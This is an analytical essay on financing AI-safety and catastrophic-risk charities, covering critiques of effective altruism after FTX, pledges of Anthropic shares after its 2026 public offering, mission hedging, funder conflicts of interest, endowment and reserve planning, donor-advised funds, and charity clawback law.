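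The philosophy itself may have encouraged the crime. Ellison testified at the trial that Bankman-Fried considered himself a utilitarian and did not think that rules against lying and stealing fitted that view. Defenders rightly point out that MacAskill's own book warns against justifying harmful acts by calculating their benefits. Most people who earned to give also did so honestly. But a movement that praises large gambles for the sake of large donations should expect to attract some people who ignore the warning, and this one had few ways to stop them.

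Jacob Davis makes a different complaint in Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026). He accepts that paying for malaria nets is better than many other kinds of charity, but objects that most of the money now goes elsewhere. By his count, Coefficient Giving made about $840 million in grants in 2025, with nearly $490 million going to long-term and existential risks and about $150 million to global health and development. He argues that much of the money for long-term and existential risks pays for conferences, think tanks and fellowships that employ other effective altruists.

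Robinson told AFP that global health had received much more money than AI "for many years". Both he and Davis can be right, because Davis's figures describe what the movement's largest funder does now. Robinson was talking about the whole movement, which includes many small donors to health charities, and AI received only a small share of Open Philanthropy's grants before 2024. Davis does overstate AI safety's share of the $490 million when he calls it the overwhelming majority. Coefficient's AI fund granted $324 million that year, about two thirds of the total.

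Paying specialists who share one's concerns isn't suspicious in itself, since the MacArthur Foundation's nuclear grants also went largely to people who worried about nuclear weapons. Davis's complaint is stronger when funders and grantees are friends or colleagues and nobody outside their circle judges the results. The Future Fund's large awards to organisations close to its own staff support the complaint. Nadav Brandes, a geneticist at the New York conference, gave AFP the usual defence that hardly anyone would take AI risk seriously today without the movement's early work. That may justify the first decade of funding, but it doesn't show that the latest $490 million was well spent.

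In *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, published in *Fortune*, the economist Elizabeth Scharpf (2026) points out that development economists such as Esther Duflo were testing which aid programmes worked years before effective altruism existed. She thinks technology founders have borrowed this research to make reckless ways of getting rich look virtuous, and that promising to give away billions does not excuse the recklessness.

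The point about originality is correct but not a serious objection, because a donor who follows Duflo's evidence does as much good as one who discovered it. Her other point extends the complaint about image from Bankman-Fried to people who have committed no crime. In their case there may be no victim to repay, so returning the money cannot be the remedy. The public can instead judge how a fortune was made separately from how its owner gives it away. Charities that depend on the owner will find that hard, much as Douglass expected the Free Church to struggle to judge slaveholders.

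## Pledges of shares in AI companies

Shares in AI companies, especially Anthropic, may be the newest large source of money for catastrophic-risk work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, a pledge worth about $118 billion at the closing price on 23 November. They can still change their minds, they cannot sell most of the shares before mid-2027, and they have not said how much would go to catastrophic-risk work.

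### What Anthropic and its people have promised

Anthropic priced its offering at $83 a share on 18 November and raised a record $81.3 billion, as Canelakes reported in *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50 the next day and closed the third session at $87.64. The offering valued the company at about $1.5 trillion on a fully diluted basis, which counts shares that staff options and convertible loans could add later.

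Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owns roughly 240 million shares, or about 1.4% of the company (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*). Chief executive Dario Amodei set out the 80% pledge in a January essay on the risks of AI. In its filing for the offering, Anthropic called the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. They specify no charity or date, so nobody could sue to enforce them, even under the lenient rules that some American courts apply to charitable promises.

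The founders can give away most of their shares and keep control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven founders has 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally, although a separate trust elects most of the board. Sataua (2026) explained in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that a founder who keeps just 2% of the voting shares held at the offering still has a say in how that company votes.

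Anthropic itself has put 846.8 million shares, 5% of the company, into a new Public Benefit Fund, a subsidiary it wholly owns. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the company chose this form over a charity so that it could switch between kinds of giving, and rules out using the shares for lobbying or political donations. The drawback is that a state attorney general, who can usually hold a charity to its stated purposes, has much less power over a company's subsidiary. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a baseline. If the baseline is the offering price, this would first happen at about $124.50 a share.

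Staff donations are the third source. About half of Anthropic's employees take part in a programme that matches pledged shares three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff. A longer-serving employee who pledges 1,000 shares therefore directs 4,000 to charity, worth about $350,000 in late November. The match costs Anthropic no cash, but it leaves other shareholders with a smaller fraction of the company. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the company had shown prospective investors a non-cash expense for the match.

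| Commitment | Value at $87.64 a share | Can the giver back out? | When money could flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-founders' 80% | $118 billion | Yes | Partly from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |
| Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | Anthropic controls the fund and its payments | No timetable |
| Staff pledges and company match | About $70 billion | Not after the shares reach a donor-advised fund | Mostly from spring 2027 |
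| Shares Dario Amodei has already given | $0.4 billion | No | When the donor-advised funds sell and make grants |

The staff figure is a *TechCrunch* estimate adjusted to the later share price. Amodei's completed gift is 4.6 million shares, less than 2% of what he would otherwise own. He still votes those shares under proxy agreements. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the filing includes two irrevocable proxies that give him the votes of charitable shareholders. The charities can sell the shares, but they cannot use the votes to criticise the company.

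Some of Anthropic's early investors are further along. Jaan Tallinn led the company's first large funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz also invested. Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). When OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, reorganised in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation received about 26% of the company, a stake then worth some $130 billion. This is a much firmer commitment than a founder's pledge because a charity already owns the shares, though the foundation and the company share most of their directors.

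A lock-up is an agreement that stops insiders from selling shares for a set time after an offering. Most Anthropic holders must wait up to 180 days, until 17 May 2027, to sell the last of their shares, and the co-founders must wait up to 365 days. Both periods can end early after the company publishes certain results. The lock-up also delays donations, because many employees cannot give away most of their shares before spring. Once a donor-advised fund receives shares, it has no legal deadline for making grants.

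### From a private valuation to spendable money

Investors in Anthropic's last private round, in the spring of 2026, paid the equivalent of $58.90 a share. The table starts from that price and follows the co-founders' shares until a research group could spend the proceeds. All the assumptions after the second row are deliberately cautious guesses.

| Step | Assumption | What remains |
|---|---|---|
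| Founders' shares | 1.69 billion shares at $58.90 | $99.3 billion |
| Pledge | All seven give 80% | $79.4 billion |
| Dilution | 5% more shares, with no rise in the company's total value | $75.6 billion |
| Lock-up | The price falls 30% before the founders can sell | $52.9 billion |
| Sale | Selling so many shares costs 10% | $47.6 billion |
| Choice of cause | A tenth goes to catastrophic-risk work | $4.8 billion |

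The table has no row for capital gains tax because the founders can avoid it by giving the shares directly, as Tallinn did with cryptocurrency. Dilution doesn't reduce the value of existing holdings when a company sells new shares for cash at a fair price, because the company gains the cash. It does reduce their value when the company issues shares as pay or to match donations. The match on staff donations alone comes to roughly 560 million shares, about 3% of the company.

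A 30% fall in the share price during the lock-up would not be unusual. In the bell-curve model used earlier for cryptocurrency, a share with a yearly volatility of 50% loses at least that much in about one year out of four.

The cost of selling depends on market depth. The founders' pledges cover about 1.35 billion shares, more than the whole public offering. If 100 million shares trade on a normal day and the charities keep to a tenth of that, they need 135 trading days, more than six months. Others will be selling too. In MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), the investor Michael Kramer counted about 1.6 billion shares that insiders could sell within 76 days of the listing, and another 1.7 billion after the annual results. He expects the extra supply to push the price down. But the release dates are public, so buyers should already have allowed for them. In a 2001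 study of nearly 2,000 lock-ups, Laura Field and Gordon Hanka found an average price fall of only about 1.5% around the release date. Anthropic's releases are unusually large compared with the number of shares already trading, so allowing for a 10% fall seems reasonable.

$4.8 billion spread over ten years would be about $480 million a year, a little less than the $566 million that the grantmakers in Manifund's bulletin gave to AI safety in 2025. Using the price on 23 November would raise the total to $7.1 billion. Changing the last row affects the total far more. It would be under $500 million if the founders gave 1% to catastrophic-risk work, and $24 billion if they gave half.

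There is little evidence for any particular figure. Amodei's essay presented the pledge as an answer to extreme concentrations of wealth. Anthropic's own announced giving includes three commitments outside catastrophic-risk work: $200 million for research and action on AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers at nonprofits, and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco area. The company also gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. That is closer to catastrophic-risk work but counts as political spending. Employees may choose differently from the company. Many joined because they worried about AI, but fundraisers for global health and animal welfare are also courting them.

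The second row may also be too generous. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". The Institute for Policy Studies, a critic of billionaire philanthropy, reported in 2025 that only one living couple among the 57 original American signatories of the Giving Pledge had fulfilled it. Soskis thinks AI donors may act faster than earlier ones because they expect great danger and great benefits soon.

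### What FTX's Anthropic shares would have been worth

FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic in 2022. Its bankruptcy estate still held nearly 8% of the company in early 2024 and sold the whole stake in the first half of that year for about $1.3 billion.

Later funding rounds would have diluted the stake. If it had shrunk to between a third and a half of its original percentage, or 2.6% to 3.9% of the company, it would have been worth roughly $40 billion to $60 billion at the valuation of the November 2026 offering. That is at least thirty times what the estate received for the stake and more than twice the value of the estate's bankruptcy plan.

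The estate was nevertheless right to sell. Customers held fixed dollar claims with capped interest, so they would have gained little if the share price had risen after the sale and could have lost a lot if Anthropic had failed. The shares did not help FTX in November 2022, because nobody can sell a large stake in a private company during a three-day run on an exchange.

Unlike the estate, a charity has no cap on its gains. If it had owned the same stake and sold nine tenths of it alongside the estate, it would have had about $1.2 billion to spend and kept shares later worth $4 billion to $6 billion. If Anthropic had failed, the charity would have lost about $130 million by keeping the last tenth. This is easy to recommend in hindsight, but a donor who sells in stages does not have to guess the best date, and with an asset like this one the date of sale matters much more than the few per cent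 lost to a poorly handled sale.

### Mission hedging

Mission hedging is another argument for keeping some AI shares, even if they are not expected to beat the market. It means holding assets that gain value when a charity's work is most needed. Brigitte Roth Tran, then an economist at the Federal Reserve, analysed the idea in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2017). A foundation that fights pollution might hold shares in polluters so that it has more money when they pollute most. A charity that works on AI risk might likewise hold shares that rise when AI advances faster than expected.

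Let *a* be the good done by one more dollar of spending, and let *R* be what a dollar invested in the asset turns into. Both depend on how fast AI advances. A dollar kept in cash stays a dollar. Moving a little money from cash into the asset does more good on average if

E[*a*(*R* − 1)] > 0, which is the same as E[*a*] × (E[*R*] − 1) + Cov(*a*, *R*) > 0.

The first term is the ordinary expected profit, multiplied by the average value of a dollar. The second is the covariance, which is positive if the asset tends to pay well when money does the most good. An investor who only wants profit ignores the covariance, but a charity can accept an asset with no expected profit, or even a small expected loss, if the covariance is large enough.

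A hypothetical charity has $100 million, and there is a one-in-four chance that AI advances fast. AI shares would grow to two and a half times their value in that case and halve if AI advances slowly, so on average they would return what they cost. One unit of good is the good a dollar does in the slow case.

| Good done by a dollar if AI is fast | Expected good, all in cash | Expected good, all in AI shares |
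|---|---|---|
| 3 units | 150 million | 225 million |
| 1 unit | 100 million | 100 million |
| 0.5 units | 87.5 million | 68.8 million |

The case for hedging therefore depends on the first column, because the shares are a worse choice than cash if money buys less in a world where AI advances quickly.

Putting everything into AI shares is also rarely best, because the hundredth good project is usually worse than the first. If the value of spending grows with the logarithm of the amount, the charity in the first row should put two thirds of its money into AI shares. It then has $200 million if AI is fast and $67 million if it is slow, matching the three-to-one ratio of needs. On these numbers, a founder with nearly everything in one AI company should sell about a third, even if they fully accept mission hedging.

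### Would the hedge pay, and could anyone use the money?

One company's share price is only loosely related to the speed of AI progress. Rapid progress could come from a competitor, or from free models that reduce what Anthropic can charge. A serious accident might lead governments to restrict AI companies, and the shares would then fall just as the danger became clear. On 23 November the Nasdaq index rose about 6% on good news from the chipmaker Nvidia, while Anthropic's shares fell 1.4%. One day is weak evidence, but a charity that wanted this hedge would do better with a mix of shares in AI developers, chipmakers and power companies. Share prices already reflect what investors expect, so shares protect only against unexpected developments.

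It is harder to judge whether money would still be useful. A doctoral student who started in the year of a windfall might finish too late. Experienced researchers would be scarce, and AI companies could offer them far more than a charity could. But funders could quickly turn money into safety work by buying computing time for AI systems that can do research. If people could check the results, this would be the strongest reason to expect late money to be valuable. Computing time would probably become more expensive too, since the companies racing ahead would want the same chips. Public campaigns can also spend large sums within months.

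Money that arrives later is more useful if somebody has already funded people and institutions able to use it. A charity could pay to train researchers now and hold AI shares to fund computing or campaigns later, since it could spend money on those at short notice.

The last problem is selling in time. US law forbids insiders to trade on important information that the public lacks, so senior executives often arrange their sales in advance, with a wait of at least 90 days before the first trade. Anthropic's founders might be the first to learn that a dangerous capability was close, and the law would forbid them to sell on that knowledge. They could give shares early to an independent charity that sold them on a fixed schedule, but that would give up some of the hedge. Donors may also not want to sell, because people whose shares have risen fivefold have profited from waiting, and a boom gives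 them reasons to expect further gains.

### Taking money from the companies one judges

Mission hedging gives a charity a financial interest in the growth it may want to slow. Suppose a think tank gets 40% of its income from a fund whose grants rise and fall with Anthropic's share price, and it proposes a licensing law that would halve that price. If the law passed, the think tank would lose a fifth of its income, and its staff would notice this even if nobody threatened them.

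Funders can also affect conclusions by choosing researchers who already think the company is responsible. The best evidence that industry money matters comes from medicine, where a 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that studies sponsored by drug and device makers reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies. The comparison is imperfect because drug companies often design the trials themselves, whereas a donor to a think tank usually has less control. But judgements about whether an AI company is acting recklessly leave more room for a funder's influence than drug trials, which have measured results.

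Secrecy about funding adds to distrust. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test built by the research group Epoch AI, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. Epoch disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on the test. Some mathematicians who had written problems said they had not known about the funding. Epoch's leaders admitted they should have been more open. There was no proof that OpenAI had misused its access, but many people trusted the score less.

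The Future of Life Institute refuses money from AI companies. METR, which tests whether AI systems can carry out long and dangerous tasks, has said that it does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it has used free access to their models and free computing credits. Any group that tests unreleased models depends partly on their makers, because a company that dislikes the results can withdraw access.

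Refusing this money is easier for FLI, which can draw on the reserves from Buterin's gift, than for a new group that may have to close without it. Deciding which gifts to refuse is also hard. A charity might turn down Anthropic's own money but accept a gift from an employee, or from a former employee who has sold every share. Even FLI has an early Anthropic investor, Tallinn, on its board. Holden Karnofsky, formerly of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025. A charity that refused every funder with such a connection would give up most of the money in AI safety.

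People who accept the money reply that the work would otherwise go undone, and that companies which create a risk ought to pay for reducing it, as a polluter pays for a clean-up. Many AI-company employees also give because they think their own industry is dangerous, and their gifts may come with less pressure than gifts from the company. A charity can also protect itself by publishing its donors, limiting how much of its income comes from any one company's shares, and selling donated shares at once.

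These replies work well for technical research that anyone can check, but they are much weaker for groups that grade AI companies, investigate them or campaign for laws the companies oppose. Selling the shares ends such a group's financial interest in their price, but the group may still hope for another gift next year. These groups have good reason to refuse money from the companies and from people who still hold large stakes in them, and other funders have good reason to replace that money.

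### How AI shares compare with cryptocurrency wealth

| | AI-company shares | Cryptocurrency |
|---|---|---|
| Legality of source | A public company with audited accounts | Anything from lawfully held ether to FTX customers' deposits |
| Liquidity | Lock-ups delay most insiders until 2027; a large market afterwards | No lock-up for most tokens; a large market for bitcoin and ether, a thin one for small tokens |
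| Volatility | Down 21% from the first trade within three sessions; no yearly record yet | About 43% a year for bitcoin, 60% to 75% for ether |
| Conflict of interest | Direct for anyone who judges AI companies | Usually small for work on AI |

The shares look much safer legally than FTX's money did. Anthropic reported $16.3 billion of revenue for the first half of 2026, and its investors, unlike FTX's customers, knew they were taking a risk. But even an honest company can fail, and Anthropic has agreed to let the chipmaker Broadcom take up to $42 billion of equipment rent in notes instead of cash, normally at 9% interest. If Anthropic became insolvent and kept giving to charity, its bankruptcy estate could try to claw back those gifts under the same rules used against FTX's grantees. This is very unlikely, because Anthropic has just raised $81 billion. Gifts from the founders' own shares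 would be safer still, because they would not come from the company.

It is too early to judge how volatile Anthropic's shares will be, but their 8.5% fall on the second day of trading was about four times a typical daily move in bitcoin. The company and employee commitments estimated by *TechCrunch* lost $12 billion in value between 19 and 23 November, more than six times what the funders in Manifund's bulletin expect to give to AI safety in all of 2026. The company fund, the staff pledges and the founders' pledges all depend on the same share price, so having all three as donors would protect a grantee from a crash no better than having one.

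Cryptocurrency donations create less conflict of interest than pledges of AI company shares. Buterin disagreed publicly with FLI's political work, but ether does not lose half its value when a government regulates AI. That independence may be worth more than a larger grant to a group whose job is to criticise AI companies.

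## Endowments, reserves and legal safeguards

Charities and donors can guard against a crash or a bankruptcy in many ways, but most of these safeguards leave less money for work in the meantime. Several protect well against falling prices but hardly at all against clawbacks. A few states have passed laws that shield charities from clawbacks, but such laws would have helped almost none of FTX's grantees, because they mainly protect gifts more than two years old and the Future Fund made its grants in 2022.

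### How long an endowment lasts

An endowment protects a charity against donors who lose their money or their interest, because the charity already has the money and has invested it. Suppose a charity has $500 million and earns 5% a year above inflation. It can spend $25 million a year indefinitely. If it spends $46 million a year, about what the Future of Life Institute (FLI) spent in 2025, the money runs out in about sixteen years. With assets *A*, return *r* and yearly spending *S*, the number of years is

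ln(*S* / (*S* − *rA*)) / ln(1 + *r*).

Here *rA* is $25 million, so the answer is ln(46/21) / ln(1.05), or 16.1. The result depends heavily on the return, which nobody knows in advance:

| Return above inflation | Spending that can continue forever | How long $46 million a year lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | $15 million a year | 13 years |
| 5% | $25 million a year | 16 years |
| 7% | $35 million a year | 21 years |

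The sixteen-year plan pays for 84% more work every year until it ends, but it is more vulnerable to investment losses. If the investments lost 30% in the first year and then earned their usual 5%, the money would last just over nine years.

A charity that always spends 5% of its current assets never runs out, but it has to cut its budget by 30% when markets fall by 30%. Yale University and some other large endowments soften this with a smoothing rule, which mixes last year's budget with a fixed share of current assets. A typical version is

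new budget = 0.8 × last year's budget + 0.2 × (5% of current assets).

After a 30% fall, the $500 million fund has $350 million left, and 5% of that is $17.5 million. The new budget is 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 17.5, or $23.5 million, a cut of only 6%. If the fund never recovered, the budget would fall gradually to about $19.5 million by the fifth year. A charity could probably manage most of that reduction by not replacing people who leave. The rule also slows growth. After a 30% rise, the budget would be only $26.5 million, which discourages the charity from hiring people it may later have to dismiss.

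The drawback of smoothing is that the charity spends a larger share of its fund just when the fund is low. In this example, it spends 6.7% of its assets in the first year after the fall. If it had kept everything in one company's shares and lost 65%, the rule would have required it to spend 12%. Smoothing therefore works only for a fund with a reasonable mix of investments.

### Saving for later or spending now

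Some donors want to keep money invested for far longer than sixteen years, an approach they call patient philanthropy. Its best-known vehicle is the Patient Philanthropy Fund, which the London charity Founders Pledge launched in 2021. The fund started with $1 million, according to *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund*. It is a trust inside Founders Pledge's British charity, which hopes to make it independent eventually, and a committee decides when to spend the money. Giving What We Can's donor page, *Patient Philanthropy Fund*, warns that the best time to spend could be "years, decades, or even centuries ahead".

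The case for waiting draws on work by Philip Trammell, an Oxford economist. Most people would rather have money now than later, so they pay others to wait, which is partly why investments earn a return. A donor who cares equally about people whenever they live can collect that payment without giving up anything they value. *Long-term investment fund at Founders Pledge*, an earlier proposal for the fund, lists this among three possible advantages of investing first. At an annual return of 5% above inflation, $1 million grows to about $130 million in a century. Donors may also know much more by then about what works.

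All this assumes that the money will still be useful. Let *c* be the yearly rise in the cost of doing the same amount of good, and *h* the yearly chance that the money becomes useless, for instance because of a catastrophe, a seizure by some government or a bad set of trustees. Waiting a year beats spending now if

(1 + *r*)(1 − *h*) > 1 + *c*.

With a 5% return and costs rising 2% a year, waiting is better than spending now only if *h*, the yearly chance that the money becomes useless, is below about 2.9%. A donor who sees a 20% chance that AI will make the money useless within ten years has an *h* of about 2.2% and should wait, while one who puts the chance at 50% has an *h* of 6.7% and should spend now. Two donors who agree about ethics and investment can therefore reach opposite conclusions because their forecasts about AI differ. The formula also omits the possibility that the work might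 reduce *h*, which favours spending now.

Founders Pledge's *Introducing the Patient Philanthropy Fund* gives the Pugwash Conferences as an example of far-sighted giving at a pivotal moment. These meetings of scientists began in 1957 and contributed to nuclear arms control. They are an odd example for a patient fund, because it mattered that the donor had money ready and was willing to use it quickly. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for the first meeting two years after Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein had called for one.

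Inside Philanthropy (2021) raised a different objection, that a fund which picks investments purely for long-term return may do harm through what it owns. That seems a serious worry for a fund that might hold AI shares for decades. But $1 million is tiny beside what grantmakers give to AI safety in a year, so this experiment has not left urgent work short of money. The dispute would matter much more if the founders of an AI company decided to save most of what they have pledged.

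An endowed charity also answers to very few people. A group that raises money every year has to persuade donors that last year's work was worthwhile. FLI now raises almost nothing from outside donors, so Vitalik Buterin, who dislikes its turn to politics, cannot put pressure on it by withholding a grant. Regulators can act against directors who misuse money, but they rarely intervene over bad judgement. This independence also lets FLI criticise AI companies without worrying about its income, so removing that independence altogether would be a mistake. A fixed closing date is probably the best compromise, because it leaves the directors free for a decade or two and stops their successors from spending the money on something nobody intended.

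### Selling tokens and keeping reserves

A charity that sells donated tokens as soon as they arrive avoids any later fall in price but gives up any later rise. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute did this with its MakerDAO tokens in 2021. Keeping donated tokens exposes a charity to the same risk as buying them, so directors who are tempted to hold on can ask whether they would have bought the tokens if the donor had given cash, and hardly any would have. If the market is too thin for a quick sale, directors can decide in advance how much to sell each day, so that staff don't have to guess the best day.

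A charity needs a reserve in case next year's gift fails to arrive, since selling the tokens doesn't protect against that. The size of the reserve it needs depends on how much it relies on one donor. If it has a reserve worth *m* months of spending and loses a share *f* of its income, the reserve lasts *m*/*f* months without any cuts.

| Reserve | After losing 30% of income | After losing 70% of income | After losing all income |
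|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 20 months | 9 months | 6 months |
| 12 months | 40 months | 17 months | 12 months |
| 18 months | 60 months | 26 months | 18 months |

A year's reserve seems a sensible target for a group that gets most of its money from one funder. If that funder left, the group would have about seventeen months to find another. That is less than half the notice that the MacArthur Foundation gave its nuclear grantees, but far more than FTX's grantees had. Building the reserve means putting off a year's worth of work, though only once. Having a reserve can also make fundraising harder, because donors often prefer a group that appears to need the money.

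A shared emergency fund would normally cost less than separate reserves, since groups rarely all need help at once. In AI safety the saving would be smaller, because most groups depend on the same funder and would need help in the same year if that funder stopped giving.

### What funders and donors can do

Funders can take on some of this risk by paying several years of a grant upfront. ProPublica had received only a third of its $5 million pandemic grant when Sam Bankman-Fried's charity stopped paying. Full payment at the start would have prevented the shortfall, but it would have left ProPublica with three times as much to lose in a clawback. A funder that pays upfront also loses the power to stop a project that is going badly.

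As a middle course, the funder can give the whole sum to an independent charity, which buys short-term government bonds that mature as each instalment falls due. The charity then pays the grantee each year unless the work has clearly stopped. This suits doctorates and other long commitments, and it protects the grantee if the donor's shares fall or the donor has a change of mind. It offers no protection if the donor turns out to have been spending other people's money, since a bankruptcy estate could try to recover the money from the charity.

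Donors can also diversify before they pledge money. In the earlier example, a donor with $900 million in one asset and $100 million in cash could afford only about $21 million a year after the asset fell by 65%. If the donor had first sold two thirds of the holding and put the proceeds into an ordinary mix of investments, which fell by 20% in the same crash, they would have $685 million left and could give about $34 million a year.

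Selling has drawbacks, including capital gains tax, a smaller say in the company and the loss of any further rise. Insuring against a fall with put options, which give their owner the right to sell an asset at a fixed price, is rarely a good alternative. Under the standard pricing formula, ignoring interest, a one-year option to sell at the current price costs about 27% of the asset's value if its volatility is 70%, and about 16% if its volatility is 40%. Paying that every year would soon use up most of a donor's holding.

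### Donor-advised funds

Many newly rich AI employees will choose a donor-advised fund, which their financial advisers will be ready to offer. Donors usually transfer their shares before the company goes public and decide later where the money should go (Fortune, 2026). This solves one problem with pledges, because once the shares are in the account, the donor can't take them back after a quarrel, a divorce or a bad year. The fund's sponsor can then sell the shares and diversify the investments.

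The sponsor of a donor-advised fund owns the money and can refuse a donor's recommendation. In April 2026 the US Justice Department indicted the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights organisation, on fraud charges. Three of the largest sponsors (Fidelity Charitable, Vanguard Charitable and DAFgiving360, founded by Charles Schwab) then stopped their donors from giving to it, although no court had convicted it and it still had its tax-exempt status. *Wall Street’s Nonprofits Use Selective, Opaque Logic to Defund Charities* (Simani, 2026), a ProPublica investigation, examined how sponsors had treated dozens of non-profits. It found that the big sponsors had gone on funding other institutions in serious legal trouble, and that the charities they cut off got no clear reason or way to appeal. A former general counsel of Vanguard Charitable told Simani that sponsors cut charities off to protect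 their own brands.

A sponsor could reasonably reply that it must make sure its grants serve charitable purposes, and that waiting is prudent when prosecutors have accused a charity of fraud. Those reasons would justify a pause under published rules, but not applying the rules selectively or refusing to explain the decision.

The investigation matters to catastrophic-risk groups because some of them campaign against powerful companies or face lawsuits from FTX's estate. Sponsors controlled more than $327 billion in 2024, and about a quarter of individual giving in the United States passes through them. If most pledges by Anthropic staff end up with a few sponsors, a cautious legal department at one of them could cut a group off from dozens of donors at once. A donor can reduce this risk by asking for the sponsor's policy in writing, splitting the money between two sponsors, or recommending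 grants early.

Early grants would also address the other weakness of these funds, delay. An account that earns 5% and gives away 5% lasts indefinitely, so a donor who never decides can create a permanent endowment by accident.

### Checking donors and recent gifts

Before accepting a large gift, a charity can ask who owns the donor company, whether it has audited accounts and which bank account the money will come from. The last question is easy to ask and might have helped in 2022, when 1Day Sooner's grant arrived from North Dimension, a company that few people outside FTX had reason to know. In a news story that DAGG Law reposted, Michele McKinnon, a lawyer who specialises in non-profits, similarly advises charities to know who their donors are and where they do business, and to follow the news about companies in financial difficulty.

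Such checks catch careless donors more often than skilled frauds. Accounting firms had approved the 2021 accounts of FTX's main companies, for example. Checks also take time, which the Future Fund's grantees were not used to spending, and it isn't worth paying $5,000 in legal fees to vet a $5,000 gift. It makes sense to closely check only gifts above a set threshold.

A gift-acceptance policy sets out in writing which gifts a charity will refuse, who decides, and what happens if the donor turns out to be a criminal. Its main benefit is that the charity sets these rules in advance, because people judge a donor more soberly before he has offered them $5 million.

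Binding grant agreements protect grantees from a solvent funder that changes its mind, though they take away some of the funder's flexibility. They offer much less protection if the funder is insolvent, because the grantee is then just one of its unsecured creditors.

The most cautious safeguard is to leave a recent gift unspent until nobody can reclaim it. That takes two years under federal bankruptcy law and four or more under many state laws, which is too long for most charities. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on the donor. Suppose a company gives a charity $1 million, and waiting two years would make the money 10% less useful. If the charity spends the gift and later has to repay it, the gift has in effect been an interest-free loan, because the charity did $1 million of work early and must cancel $1 million of work later. The damage comes from the disruption, such as dismissing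 staff, paying lawyers and explaining to other donors why their gifts went to the company's creditors. If that disruption did as much harm as losing another $1 million, waiting would be worthwhile only if the chance of a clawback were above about 9%.

Few established donors are that risky. A three-year-old cryptocurrency exchange may have been, though hardly anyone in the field thought so at the time. But once a donor is visibly in trouble, grantees are clearly right to hold back whatever money remains, as the Alignment Research Center and Effective Ventures did in November 2022.

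### The Charity Commission's inquiry into Effective Ventures

FTX's gifts to the movement led to only one full regulatory inquiry, into Effective Ventures. Its British half reported itself to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, eight days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. At the time, the charity held £3.3 million and $300,000 from FTX and related entities. The commission opened a statutory inquiry on 19 December 2022 and published its findings in May 2024.

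The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) concluded that the trustees had acted "diligently and quickly" after the collapse. They set the FTX money apart and obtained a "defence against money laundering" from the National Crime Agency. This defence protects people who need to handle money they suspect is criminal from being prosecuted for it. The trustees also took independent legal advice and repaid $4,246,503 of the group's settlement, while the American charity paid the other $22.5 million.

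The commission was more critical of how the charity had worked before. Two trustees also held positions with Bankman-Fried's charities. Nick Beckstead was chief executive of the FTX Foundation, and William MacAskill was an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund. As a result, it was sometimes unclear whether they were acting for Effective Ventures or for its donor. The charity had rules on conflicts of interest but trained nobody in them, and until October 2022 it did not require new trustees to disclose possible conflicts. Its staff had not consistently followed its financial policies as its income grew, and it had no dedicated finance team until 2022. The commission found no evidence that either man had acted against the charity's interests or that the conflicts had affected its FTX money.

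Effective Ventures (2024) welcomed the report as a finding of "no wrongdoing". That is fair as a legal summary, but it omits that the charity handled millions of pounds for years without a proper finance department. Neither the inquiry nor the Mintz investigation settled what the trustees had heard about Bankman-Fried's character before 2022.

The charity excluded the two trustees from decisions about FTX, and both later resigned. It also strengthened its finance and legal teams and rewrote its policies. *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*, the group's own account of its reforms, covers these measures but not how people's beliefs changed after FTX. Effective Ventures' decision to split its projects into independent organisations was probably the most useful change, because while they shared a legal entity, a claim over one project's grant could threaten the money of all the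 others. Each project now has to find its own board and pay for its own accounts.

None of these reforms would have prevented the clawback, because Effective Ventures would have owed the estate the same money even with perfect paperwork. Better rules on conflicts of interest might have given a board member reason to ask harder questions about the charity's largest new donor. But the field is so small that a charity would struggle to fill its board if it barred everyone with ties to a major funder.

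### State laws that shield charities

Tom Petters, a Minnesota businessman and well-known donor, ran a Ponzi scheme, in which a fraudster pays earlier investors with later investors' money. After it collapsed in 2008, a trustee, Doug Kelley, began recovering Petters's gifts to charities. Kelley had dealt with 59 charities and recovered $14.3 million of a possible $22.5 million by the time Tevlin wrote the newspaper column *Minn. law helps charities limit their exposure to clawbacks*. Some large institutions repaid millions without a lawsuit. Big Brothers Big Sisters of the Greater Twin Cities, a mentoring charity, had received more than $200,000 and spent it years before.

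Big Brothers Big Sisters led a campaign to change the law, and in 2012 Minnesota cut the period for reclaiming gifts to charities from six years to two, including in lawsuits already under way. The charity then settled for $20,000, partly because of the new law and partly because it had let a forensic accountant examine its books, which showed Kelley that it had little cash. He dropped five other cases because the charities couldn't pay. A charity with a healthy reserve would presumably have got less sympathy, so the reserve that protects a charity from a market crash also makes it a better target for an estate.

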